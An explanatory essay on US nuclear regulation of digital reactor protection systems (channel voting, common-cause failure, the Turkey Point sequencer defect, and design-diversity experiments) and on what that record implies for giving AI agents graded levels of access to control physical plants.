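# US nuclear regulation of digital safety systems as a precedent for AI agents in physical control

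## Reactor protection systems and the question they raise for AI

A reactor protection system shuts down a nuclear reactor when a measurement, such as coolant pressure or neutron level, crosses a set limit. An engineered safety features actuation system starts the pumps, valves and generators that keep the fuel cool and the building sealed during an accident. Both belong to a plant's instrumentation and control (I&C), the sensors, logic and actuators that measure the plant's state and act on it. The first American plants used analog circuits and relays for these systems, and since the 1970s designers have proposed using software instead. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, has been cautious about those proposals because the same software error could be present in every copy of a safety system.

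Owners of power, water and chemical plants now face a related choice about AI agents, systems that plan and act with limited human direction. The NRC has a long record of deciding how far to trust software with dangerous machinery. Understanding that record requires some knowledge of what the old equipment does.

### From a broken pipe to a running pump

If a pipe breaks in a pressurized-water reactor, which uses high pressure to keep its cooling water liquid, water escapes and pressure falls in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates it. The steps and settings that follow are for Westinghouse plants and come from the *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, written by the NRC's training center.

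Pressure transmitters send a continuous signal to a bistable, an electronic switch with an adjustable setpoint. When pressure falls to 1,865 pounds per square inch (psi), the bistable's output voltage drops to zero. Engineers call this on-off signal digital, though it involves no computer. The signal goes to two separate sets of logic, train A and train B, where relays hold contacts closed while the bistables supply current. Once the outputs of two of the four pressure channels have dropped to zero, the open contacts cut the current that keeps the reactor trip breakers shut. The breakers open, the rod drive mechanisms lose power, and the control rods fall into the core and stop the chain reaction.

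The fuel still gives off heat from radioactive decay, and the cooling water is still draining out of the break. When two of three channels show that pressurizer pressure has fallen to 1,807 psi, the logic starts emergency injection. It energizes master relays, each of which drives up to four slave relays, and the slave relays start pumps and move valves. Three sets of pumps then push borated water (boron absorbs neutrons) from a storage tank into the pipes that lead to the core. The same signal closes valves on non-essential lines through the containment building, starts auxiliary feedwater, and starts the diesel generators even if the grid is still supplying power. If the pressurizer signal fails, a pressure rise of 3.5 psi inside containment triggers the same sequence. Later designs also pair a reactor trip with engineered safety features. According to the *AP1000 Design Control Document*,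 which covers a newer Westinghouse reactor, a loss of coolant requires a trip plus one or more of these features.

The NRC manual uses "reactor protection system" for both shutting down the reactor and starting emergency cooling. It helps to name these separately because they respond differently to a loss of power. Cutting the power trips the reactor, so shutdown has a safe default. Emergency cooling has no such default because the relays need current to start a pump and the pump needs current to run. That is one reason each train has its own power supply and pumps.

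A timer prevents operators from interrupting injection for the first minute or so, because stopping the sequence halfway could leave valves in the wrong position. When the timer expires, they can press a reset button, which removes the start signal but does not turn anything off. They then stop pumps one at a time, following emergency procedures. The designers therefore limited even trained operators' authority over the protective action when a mistaken intervention would do the most harm.

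Risk estimates in the same manual for two Westinghouse plants show how much depends on this equipment. Because the protection system almost always works, its failure contributes to only 6.3 percent of estimated core damage risk at Surry in Virginia and 1.3 percent at Sequoyah in Tennessee. If the system were certain to fail, core damage would be about 1,300 times as frequent at Surry and 450 times as frequent at Sequoyah.

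### Channels and voting

A channel is one of several parallel copies of a measurement and its logic. Each has its own sensor, wiring route and power source, so that a fire or a failed battery disables at most one. The designer has to choose how many channels must agree before the system acts.

The NRC's *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training chapter on plants by another manufacturer, Combustion Engineering, compares systems with two, three and four channels. If there are two channels and either can trip the reactor, one faulty sensor causes a needless shutdown. If there are three and two must agree, one faulty sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. During testing, however, technicians put the channel under test in a tripped state, so either of the other two can shut the plant down alone. With a fourth channel, technicians can bypass one and still have a two-out-of-three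 system.

To illustrate the trade-off between missed and false trips, suppose each channel has a 1% chance of failing to trip when it should and a 1% chance of tripping falsely, and that the channels fail independently.

| Voting rule | Chance of missing a real emergency | Chance of a false shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| One out of two | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Two out of three | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |
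| Two out of four | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 1,700 |

Two-out-of-four voting misses an emergency only if three channels fail silently at the same time, which is why its probability of missing one is so low. The votes must also concern the same quantity, so one low-pressure signal plus one high-power signal does not trip a Combustion Engineering reactor.

All the figures in the table depend on the channels failing independently. If all four channels have the same defect, voting offers no protection against it. The NRC came to fear that software could cause this kind of failure, known as common-cause failure.

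### Safety-related and ordinary control equipment

Most of a plant's automation is ordinary control equipment that holds the plant at its operating point by moving rods, adjusting feedwater and matching output to the turbine. The plant relies on safety-related equipment during and after an accident to shut the reactor down, keep the coolant boundary intact and limit any release. The NRC applies much stricter rules to this equipment. A protection system must still work after any single failure, technicians must be able to test it, and its parts must survive the heat, pressure and radiation of an accident. In its review plan for reactor trip systems, the NRC counts everything from the sensors to the actuation devices as part of the system, including software and firmware.

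The steam generators show why the separation matters. After a trip, the water level in them drops sharply. The level control system, working as designed, would respond by pumping in feedwater at a high rate, which would overcool the reactor. The safety signal therefore shuts off main feedwater. A controller that is sound in normal operation can be harmful in an accident, so the protection system has to be able to override it.

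Federal rules therefore require that a control system failure not disable the protection system. Combustion Engineering met the requirement by giving control and protection separate sensors. Westinghouse let some control systems share the protection system's measurements, but only through isolation amplifiers, which pass a signal out and prevent a short circuit on the receiving side from affecting the protection system. Signals sent out this way never return to the protection racks. The control side also has its own limits, which act before the protection system does. In a Westinghouse plant, an interlock stops the withdrawal of control rods at 103 percent power, and the protection system trips the reactor at 109 percent.

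### What changes when software replaces circuits

Plant owners had good reasons to want newer equipment. A relay-based protection system for a large Westinghouse plant has about 750 relays and 4,000 contacts. Its solid-state successor, still hard-wired, fits in six cabinets instead of fourteen and cuts a four-hour logic test to about one hour. Digital equipment can also check itself continuously while the reactor runs. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, NRC staff proposed making the agency's existing policy on digital failures more flexible and acknowledged that digital technologies increase reliability and provide safety benefits (Dorman, 2022).

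The difficulty is knowing that the equipment will work. Benner and Arndt (2021) explain in *How the NRC modernized its digital I&C infrastructure* why this is harder for software than for analog circuits. Physics governs an analog circuit, and its output varies smoothly with its input, so an engineer can test a sample of conditions, compare the results with a model, and trust the behavior in between. Software can't be trusted this way, because a minor error in design or coding can produce unexpected behavior at one particular input. In 1997 the NRC therefore shifted its focus toward how developers specify, write and check the code, and kept testing as a supplement.

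The other difference is in how the systems are copied. Two analog instruments of the same model are separate physical objects, each with its own wear and small defects. Software has no material presence, as Benner and Arndt put it, so its "manufacturing" is the coding, and every redundant channel receives the same code. Digital systems also tend to combine functions that used to run in separate equipment. The NRC's *Digital Instrumentation and Controls Research* page lists complexity, unanticipated interactions and emergent behaviors among the problems that traditional equipment did not pose.

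### Who decides at the NRC

Three parts of the NRC matter for this history. The staff, made up of career engineers, lawyers and managers, reviews applications, writes guidance and proposes policy. The Commission, which has up to five members appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, makes policy. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of outside technical experts, reviews safety questions and gives advice, which the Commission may decline.

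In a 2022 paper, Dorman, who headed the staff as executive director for operations, asked the Commission to widen its policy on digital failures. The staff had already held public meetings, considered proposals from the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, and presented the idea to an ACRS subcommittee. The ACRS can also prompt work itself. At its urging, the NRC hired the National Research Council in 1994 to study how to regulate digital I&C.

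At a plant that is already running, policy takes effect mostly through license amendments, changes to the license that the NRC must approve in advance. The license includes technical specifications, which set the plant's operating limits, so even changing a number can require an amendment. Owners may make lesser changes on their own authority if the changes meet the criteria of a rule called 10 CFR 50.59. Replacing a whole protection system with software requires an amendment, as it did at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, where the NRC approved such a project. NRC staff review digital systems during design, but they review most other components after the design is finished.

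### AI agents and four levels of access

The agents at issue are systems built on a language model that plan and take actions through software tools, with limited human direction. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies, defines agents more loosely, as software that processes data, makes decisions and starts autonomous actions using AI models. (Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment.) According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the international report describes models as less reliable on projects with many steps and still limited in reasoning about the physical world.

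"Giving an agent control" of a plant could mean very different things. Four levels of access cover the range.

With read-only access, the agent receives plant data but cannot send anything back. It might monitor a pump's vibration for signs of a failing bearing. The isolation amplifier does this in hardware, and CISA recommends a network version in which the plant pushes data out and the AI system has no persistent connection into the plant. At this level, an agent's error can affect the plant only if a person acts on it.

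With advisory access, the agent recommends and an operator decides. During the pipe break, an agent might wrongly tell the control room that the falling pressure reading came from a bad sensor, but the protection system would still trip the reactor. The danger is the agent's effect on the staff. CISA warns of false alarms that distract operators, plausible but invented information, and manual skills that fade as staff come to rely on the tool.

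Setpoint access allows the agent to change the targets that ordinary control systems hold, such as power output or steam generator level. An error at this level disturbs the plant directly, and the protection system has to catch it. CISA cautions that trouble can escalate before operators notice, and advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. This level excludes the protection system's own setpoints, because an agent that could change them would be deciding when the reactor trips. In Combustion Engineering plants, for example, the overpower trip stays roughly 10 points above current power, up to a ceiling of 106.5 percent, and an operator raises it in steps by pressing buttons as power climbs.

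Such an agent would have protection access, the highest level, at which its output helps determine whether a shutdown or an injection happens. It might replace a channel or the voting logic, or have authority to bypass, block or reset them. CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. This guidance covers critical infrastructure in general and has no legal force, but a nuclear reviewer would probably reach a similar conclusion.

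These levels measure which equipment an agent can affect and give little information about how closely anyone supervises it. The NRC's 2022 draft AI strategy, as described in Nextgov's *Regulatory Agency Issues First Document Addressing AI in Nuclear Operations* (2022), instead ranked AI uses by autonomy, based on how the human and the machine interact. An agent could work unsupervised for weeks with read-only access, while another that needs a human signature for every step might be able to change the trip logic.

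### A model or a warning

The case for treating the NRC's caution as a model is that the agency's concerns about software apply more strongly to AI agents. No physical law lets an engineer predict an agent's output between two tested inputs, and developers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input can produce different answers. Four copies of one model, voting on whether to trip a reactor, might well make the same mistake. On this view, the NRC's remedy also applies to AI agents, so the applicant should have to keep an independent backup that the agent cannot interfere with and show that the backup would work.

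The case for treating this history as a warning begins with its effects on the plants. Benner and Arndt, whose account is broadly favorable to the agency, report that an industry panel complained to the Commission in 2006 about utilities' ability to license digital safety systems at all. Years later, many companies were still reluctant to try unless the process became more efficient and predictable. Meanwhile, the analog equipment aged, and operators went without the self-checking and reliability that the agency's own staff credited to digital systems. If the older equipment was less safe, the caution also had a safety drawback.

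The choice between these readings depends partly on engineering (how often copies of the same software fail together, whether a different design fails separately, and what testing can prove) and partly on whether the delays came from the safety requirement or from how the NRC administered it. The answer may differ by level of access. Requiring an independent backup makes obvious sense for an agent in the protection path, but much less for one that only reads vibration data.

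## Common-cause failure in digital safety systems

Voting among channels works when the channels fail separately. *Common-Cause Failure Mitigation Practices and Knowledge Gaps* (Wood, Pullum and colleagues, 2012), a review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes how they can fail together. It starts from the International Atomic Energy Agency's definition of common-cause failure, in which two or more systems or components fail because of a single event or cause. An international standard describes the mechanism, in which a latent fault lies harmless in several copies of a system until a trigger activates it in all of them at about the same time.

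The fault may come from a mistake in the requirements, a design that cannot withstand its operating conditions, or an error in building the system. The trigger may be an unusual sequence of measurements, an operator's command, a clock reaching a certain value, or an external event such as an electrical surge. Redundant channels measure the same plant, so an unusual event tends to reach all of them together.

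Three other kinds of failure resemble common-cause failure but have different remedies. A random failure, such as a relay coil burning out in one channel, is independent of failures in the other channels, so an engineer can multiply the separate probabilities to find the chance of losing two. That calculation is invalid for common-cause failures. A single point of failure is one part that everything depends on, such as a power supply feeding all four channels. The designer can remove it by giving each channel its own supply. In a cascading failure, one breakdown causes the next, as when a pump stops and the remaining pumps overload. Isolating the equipment stops the spread, which is why Westinghouse put isolation amplifiers between protection and control.

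Separate power supplies and isolation do not protect against a design error that every channel contains. People who review plant events often count a shared power supply or communication link as a common cause too, so the two kinds of failure are not always separated in practice.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose four channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, and any two can trip the reactor. The system then misses an emergency only when three or four channels fail. If the failures are independent, and *p* is the failure probability of one channel, the chance is

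4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴ ≈ 4 × (0.001)³ = 4 × 10⁻⁹,

or about 4 in a billion.

Now suppose that 1 percent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables all four. Engineers call this fraction the beta factor, β. The chance of missing an emergency becomes approximately

4[(1 − β)*p*]³ + β*p* ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹ + 1 × 10⁻⁵.

The shared failures contribute 1 in 100,000, about 2,500 times as much as the independent ones. A fifth channel would reduce the independent part to about 5 in a trillion and leave the shared part unchanged. Making every channel ten times more reliable would cut the independent part a thousandfold and the shared part tenfold. The two parts would be equal only if about one channel failure in 250,000 were shared.

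The 1 percent is only an illustration. For a design error in software that runs in every channel, the beta factor is close to 1, because an input that makes one copy fail will usually make the others fail too. Against such an error, four channels offer about as much protection as one. Comparing the channels does not reveal the error, since they all produce the same wrong answer, and a replacement circuit card runs the same program.

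A common-cause failure destroyed the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, in 1996. Wood and colleagues describe two guidance units, one active and one on standby, that ran identical software on identical hardware. Each shut itself down after trying to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format that was too small to hold it. The standby failed 72 milliseconds before the active unit, so the flight computer could not switch to it. The rocket began to break up about 37 seconds after liftoff, at a cost of more than $370 million. Its engineers had reused the code from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly. Wood and colleagues attribute the oversight to a habit of treating every possible failure like a random hardware failure, for which an identical backup is a good remedy.

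### The Turkey Point sequencers

A similar defect went unnoticed for about three years at Turkey Point, a two-reactor plant in Florida. After an accident, a device called a load sequencer starts the emergency pumps and fans in a set order, so that they do not all draw starting current at once. Turkey Point had four sequencers, one for each of two trains at each reactor, and all four used programmable controllers with the same logic. The owner, Florida Power & Light, explained the defect in an event report that the NRC published as *Design Defect in Safeguards Bus Sequencer Test Logic* (1995).

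On November 3, 1994, Unit 3 was at full power and Unit 4 was shut down for refueling. Technicians at Unit 4 sent a test signal for safety injection, which should have started injection pumps at both reactors. One Unit 3 pump did not start. An indicator light on its sequencer showed that the signal had arrived, so the sequencer had failed to send the pump a start command.

The cause was the sequencer's self-test. In automatic mode, each sequencer ran through a cycle of simulated emergencies lasting about 16 hours, with most steps taking an hour. During a test, the program inhibited the start signals so that no pump would run. A real emergency signal should have ended the test and lifted the inhibition. In five of the steps, however, a real signal that arrived more than 15 seconds into the step ended the test but left the inhibition in place, because the logic had latched and the real signal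 kept it latched. Each sequencer was therefore unable to respond properly for about five hours in every 16. The defect did not affect accidents in which the plant also lost grid power.

Both the designer of the logic and the independent engineer who checked it missed the interaction between the test logic and the inhibition. The developers' tests didn't reveal it either, because nobody sent real signals during every step of the self-test. Consultants the owner hired afterwards criticized the checking plan for relying almost entirely on testing, with too little analysis of the requirements and design.

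The plant had also missed an earlier sign of the defect. The sequencers had entered service in autumn 1991, and operators had left the automatic self-test off for much of the time since. The sequencers had been needed four times in that period. In three of those events the self-test was not running, and the equipment worked. In the fourth, early in 1994, a Unit 4 injection pump did not start. Staff could not reproduce the problem and recorded it as an intermittent failure. Once engineers knew about the defect, they could reproduce the failure on a simulator, and the owner concluded that the defect had probably caused it.

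The danger depended mostly on how quickly operators could start the pumps by hand. Six control room crews each ran three simulated accidents with failed sequencers. In the scenarios that the defect could affect, the slowest crew took 3 minutes 15 seconds to start the equipment. Westinghouse calculated that after the largest pipe break, the fuel would exceed the NRC's temperature limit if injection was delayed by more than about four minutes. Crews would therefore probably have acted in time, but with less than a minute to spare in the worst accident. In training the previous summer, however, crews had needed four to five minutes to finish lining up all the equipment. Smaller breaks would have allowed much more time. The owner estimated that the defect raised the frequency of core damage by 3.2 percent, pessimistically assuming that all four sequencers ran their test cycles in step.

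That assumption matters because the four sequencers shared a defect but would not necessarily fail at the same moment. One might have been in a vulnerable step while another was not. A second software error, which the consultants found in their review, shows this more clearly. If a signal of very high containment pressure arrived during a particular 60-millisecond window, about 13 seconds after the accident signal, the containment spray pump might not start automatically. Both trains would fail only if the signals fell within the window on both sequencers. In earlier tests, the two trains' spray pumps had started 90 to 500 milliseconds apart. Small differences in timing can thus protect one copy of a program from an error that disables another. However, the designers had not planned this protection, and the self-test defect was far less sensitive to timing.

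As a temporary safety measure, the owner switched off the sequencers' automatic self-test and had staff inspect the cabinets every eight hours. Continuous self-checking is one of the main advantages of digital equipment, but here it had introduced the fault. According to a later supplement in the NRC's records, engineers found a third problem, with the automatic closing of certain circuit breakers, while preparing to fix the first two. NRC inspectors cited inadequate review and testing of the 1991 installation as an apparent violation. They also judged that the owner had responded too narrowly to a notice about a sequencer self-test problem at another plant.

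### What the event reports count

Other plants have also reported digital failures, and several groups have tried to count them. The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (2026), written by engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, summarizes the earlier counts and adds two. The largest earlier count is a 2008 review by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research organization. One of the Idaho counts found 636 potentially digital events from 1997 to 2023 in an industry database that also records routine problems. The other covers only events that plants reported to the NRC and appears in the table with the earlier counts.

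| Reviewer | Period | Digital events | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | 1990–1993 | 79 | 30 (38%) came from software errors |
| EPRI | 1987–2006 | 322 | 104 (32%) involved a defect common to redundant equipment |
| Brookhaven National Laboratory | 2005 to May 2016 | 97 | 18 (19%) were potential or confirmed common-cause failures |
| Idaho National Laboratory | 2016–2023 | 43 | 20 (47%) were related to software |

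Of EPRI's 322 events, 49 involved safety-related equipment, and 27 of those involved a common defect. None of the 27 disabled an entire safety system. EPRI linked only one potential failure of that kind to software, a flaw in an automatic self-test that could have blocked safety injection. The description fits Turkey Point. Software design was a minor cause of the safety-related events, less frequent than hardware failures, human errors and poor procedures.

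In the 273 events outside the safety systems, EPRI found 77 common defects, and faulty hardware and software designs played a larger part than in the safety systems. The systems outside often shared power supplies and communication links, a practice that the rules for safety equipment restrict. The failures in Idaho's count of reports to the NRC were also concentrated in ordinary control equipment. Turbine control and feedwater control accounted for about 40 percent of the failures, compared with 7 percent for reactor protection and 5 percent for safety features actuation. Digital faults caused 19 of about 340 unexpected reactor trips from 2016 to 2023.

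A software error does not always cause a common-cause failure, so the software shares in the table are a poor measure of how often redundant channels fail together. Many of the errors affected a single controller. Some caused spurious actuation, in which a system acts when it isn't needed, rather than a failure to act in an emergency. Common-cause failures can also happen without software. One of Brookhaven's cases involved a wrong torque value that kept containment isolation valves from closing at the Oconee plant in South Carolina in 2011.

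EPRI's figures would also overstate the beta factor if used as an estimate of it. Common defects appeared in 55 percent of its safety-related events, far above the 1 percent in the arithmetic. But federal rules require a report when one cause disables two independent channels, and usually don't when a single channel fails and technicians promptly repair it. The event reports therefore leave out many of the independent failures that belong in the denominator.

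Event reports also leave out successes. EPRI gave the example of digital feedwater controls. Anecdotal evidence suggested that these had greatly improved reliability, but the database contained mainly their failures, including several common-cause ones. Without knowing how many digital systems were running, or how often plants called on them, nobody can turn a count of failures into a failure rate. The Idaho engineers found that digital events rose from 1.4 percent of all event reports in 2016 to 5.6 percent in 2023. For the same reason, that rise could reflect worse equipment, more digital equipment, or fewer reports about everything else.

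The search methods also miss events. The Idaho engineers searched for words such as "software" and "processor" and then read 206 reports to find their 43. The search would probably have missed a report whose writer never suspected software, which can happen when staff do not know that a device contains any. In a European review of events from 2013 to 2018, one plant discovered software in the relays that controlled its emergency diesel generators years after installing the relays. *Investigation of Digital Instrumentation and Control System Failure Modes*, an Oak Ridge study that drew on seven nuclear and non-nuclear databases, also found the data too poor for its purposes.

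### Few recorded failures and few real demands

The industry objects to the NRC's caution because EPRI found no case, in twenty years of American experience, in which a common defect actually disabled a whole digital safety system. If such failures are that rare, an expensive backup against them may add little safety, and the extra equipment introduces its own faults and needs maintenance.

Another part of the objection is that older equipment has the same weakness. Oak Ridge's *Technical Basis for Evaluating Software-Related Common-Cause Failures* treats common-cause failure as a credible threat even in well-established analog designs. The NRC warned plants in *Information Notice 94-19* (1994) that cold fuel oil could disable all of their emergency diesel generators at once. Turkey Point had a similar problem before it had software sequencers. According to an NRC notice, its owner reported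 in 1986 design deficiencies in the emergency power system that could have made the plant lose all of its diesels.

*Update on Common-Cause Failure Experience and Mitigation Practices* (Wood, Muhlheim and colleagues, 2013) added two cases from nuclear plants to the examples from other industries in Oak Ridge's earlier review: an electrical failure at Forsmark in Sweden and the accident at Fukushima Dai-ichi in Japan. Both began with external events or conditions that the designers had not adequately provided for. Neither review estimates how often such failures occur, because the examples were chosen to illustrate the problem. The cases show that redundant equipment can fail together for many reasons other than code.

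Analog systems can also suffer common-cause failures, but this does not show that analog and digital systems carry equal risk. Cold fuel oil, for example, is a physical condition that engineers can anticipate, measure and correct with a heater. Wood and colleagues agree that analog systems can contain latent design errors, but explain that the concern is greater for digital systems because they are too complex to test exhaustively. Digital systems also combine more functions, so an error in a shared platform could affect more of the plant.

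The main objection to the claim that such failures are rare is that safety systems seldom have to act, so a fault can go unnoticed for years. At Turkey Point, only one of the four real events seems to have occurred while the self-test was running, and in that event a pump failed to start. A review of the plant's records in the summer of 1994 would have found three successes, one intermittent pump failure and no software problem. The defect was discovered because a refueling test happened to send a signal during a vulnerable step.

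Arithmetic supports the reply. If a shared defect disabled a system once in every 1,000 demands on average, a hundred times the rate in the four-channel example, there would still be about a 90% chance of seeing no such failure in a hundred real demands. EPRI acknowledged that it had too few demands on safety systems to draw statistical conclusions. American plants had also been slow to install digital equipment in those systems, which limited the experience further.

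Even so, hidden faults are only one explanation for a clean record. EPRI suggested that the shortage of failures might also reflect good design, since safety systems are simple and their developers test them rigorously. The regulator's caution may have contributed to that good design. If it did, the policy is partly responsible for the low number of failures that critics cite against it. The event reports are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

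In his 2022 paper, Dorman told the Commission that there was still too little experience to estimate the probability of digital common-cause failure reliably. The staff would consider calculations that assumed a deliberately high probability, but for the most safety-significant systems it would not accept an applicant's claim that good design had made the probability low. Liu, Ma and Lane's *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (2026) still found the reliability of digital systems difficult to quantify, because operating experience was limited and analysts did not classify failures consistently.

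## Diversity and whether different designs fail independently

Diversity means performing a function by different designs or principles, so that one flaw is unlikely to defeat all of them. Designers can use it instead of relying on copies of a program when they cannot estimate how often the copies will fail together. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes diversity as protection against uncertainty and observes that engineers use more of it as the uncertainty or the consequences of failure grow.

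Diversity is distinct from redundancy, physical separation and independence, though people often confuse them. To a plant engineer, independence means that no shared wire, power supply or data link can carry a failure between channels. Turkey Point's identical sequencers could have had redundancy, separation and independence and still contained the same error. Two pumps from different manufacturers, side by side on one power supply, would be diverse but neither separate nor independent.

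Statisticians use "independent" more strictly. Two systems are statistically independent if learning that one has failed does not change the chance that the other has. Two such systems, each failing once in 1,000 demands, would fail together once in a million demands. A backup with a different design deserves more credit the closer it comes to that condition.

### Kinds of diversity in a nuclear plant

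Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, a 1994 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report for the NRC, distinguishes six kinds of diversity. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Kind | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human | The people who design, check and maintain the system | Two companies develop the main system and its backup without contact |
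| Design | The approach to the problem | Relays in one system, microprocessors in the other |
| Software | The program | Two programs decide by different algorithms whether to trip the reactor |
| Functional | The physical action | Control rods drop into the core, or pumps inject borated water |
| Signal | The measurement that starts the action | Low pressurizer pressure or high containment pressure starts injection |
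| Equipment | The hardware that does a similar job | Trip breakers from two manufacturers |

A system can have one kind of diversity and lack the others. In the Westinghouse plants described earlier, for example, both injection signals in the table go through the same logic. If that logic were software, one error could block the response to both.

*Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (Wood, Belles and colleagues, 2010) groups the options for a digital system into three strategies. A designer can pair different technologies, such as a computer and an analog circuit. If both systems are digital, they can use different approaches, such as a microprocessor that runs a program and a gate array, a chip with configurable circuits. The least diverse option is to use the same approach with different architectures, such as microprocessors from two unrelated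 families. The less the technologies differ, the more the designer has to rely on separate teams, signals and functions. According to the NRC, the strategies apply only after an applicant's defense-in-depth and diversity assessment has found that a safety system needs diversity. An NRC study described in Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) found that space, aviation and chemical-industry guidance handles common-cause failure in broadly comparable ways.

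A list of the differences between designs does not show how much protection each difference gives. Researchers have measured this protection most directly for software, by having many people write their own versions of the same program.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority answer. Engineers had proposed it for reactor shutdown systems, and Airbus ran two separately written programs in the A310's slat and flap controls. Advocates of the method expected the versions to fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

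Their programmers were students in advanced classes, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each wrote a Pascal program to read radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor in a simplified antimissile system. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and the researchers answered questions only by email. Each student received 15 sample inputs with correct answers. The finished program had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each program so that a common test would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests.

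Six of the 27 programs never failed, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of inputs, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent level.

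Programs written far apart still failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program also failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same input.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. Several had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which happens when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one of them handled only one of these cases. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that people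 working separately make mistakes on the same parts. They did not blame the specification, which researchers had already corrected through use in an earlier experiment.

### Objections to the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist and leading advocate of N-version programming, argued with his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph that the experiment had measured a casual programming process. Its programmers were students who worked alone on a class project with no required development method, and one of them solved the problem in 327 lines. The critics also considered 200 acceptance tests far too few for critical software. In UCLA's own later experiment, two-person teams wrote flight-control programs in six languages under stricter rules, and the 82 faults found before acceptance included only one identical pair.

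In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also objected that the UCLA team had counted matching faults instead of simultaneous failures. In their own programs, mistakes in apparently unrelated parts of the code had caused failures on the same input. UCLA's 64-page specification had also prescribed the algorithms, which left the teams little room to differ.

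Knight and Leveson's best evidence was a NASA-led replication, reported by Eckhardt and colleagues (1991) in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The group, which included Kelly, collected 20 programs from four universities using a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The replication answers the complaint about casual methods fairly well. It does not settle whether professional teams writing large systems would do better, since all these experiments used students and small programs. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied, though they noted that their most experienced real-time programmer had made several of the same mistakes as the others.

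Joseph raised a different objection, that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if the failed versions make the same error, because otherwise the disagreement is visible. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no majority has still failed. Who is right depends on whether the equipment has a safe default. Sweden's railways ran two programs for signaling and turned the lights red whenever the results differed. A reactor trip could work the same way, but emergency cooling has no such default.

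Knight and Leveson's experiment also showed a benefit that people who cite it against diversity tend to leave out. Groups of three programs, voting two out of three, failed on average about 4 times in 100,000, compared with 70 in 100,000 for single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed about 1 time in a million. In the NASA experiment, voting reduced the average failure rate about thirtyfold. But reliability varied widely, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some of Knight and Leveson's three-program groups were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

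### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together even when the programmers work in isolation. Their model assumes a large population of programmers who could write the program. For each input *x*, θ(*x*) is the fraction of them whose programs would fail on it. Later writers call θ(*x*) the difficulty of the input.

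If two programmers come from this population at random and never communicate, the chance that both their programs fail on a particular *x* is θ(*x*)². But nobody knows which input will come next, so the overall chance is the average of θ² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. By the definition of variance, that average has two parts:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the average difficulty, which is also the failure rate of a typical single program. Its square is the joint failure rate two programs would have if they failed independently. The variance measures how much difficulty changes from input to input. It is zero only in the unlikely case that every input is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and the joint failure rate is higher than it would be under independence.

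Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, that each version has a 10 percent chance of failing on a hard input, and that no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs (0.01 × 0.1). Two versions both fail on 1 in 10,000 inputs (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1), compared with 1 in a million if their failures were independent. The formula also gives 1 in 10,000, with 0.000001 from the squared average and 0.000099 from the variance.

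If the first version fails on an input, that input must be a hard one, so the second version's chance of failing on it is 1 in 10 rather than 1 in 1,000.

The table keeps each version's failure rate at 1 in 1,000 and changes only how concentrated the failures are.

| Share of inputs that are hard | Chance of failing on a hard input | Chance that both versions fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
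| 10% | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

In the last row everyone makes the same mistakes, so a second version adds nothing. Testing each version alone could not distinguish the four rows, because a single version looks the same in all of them.

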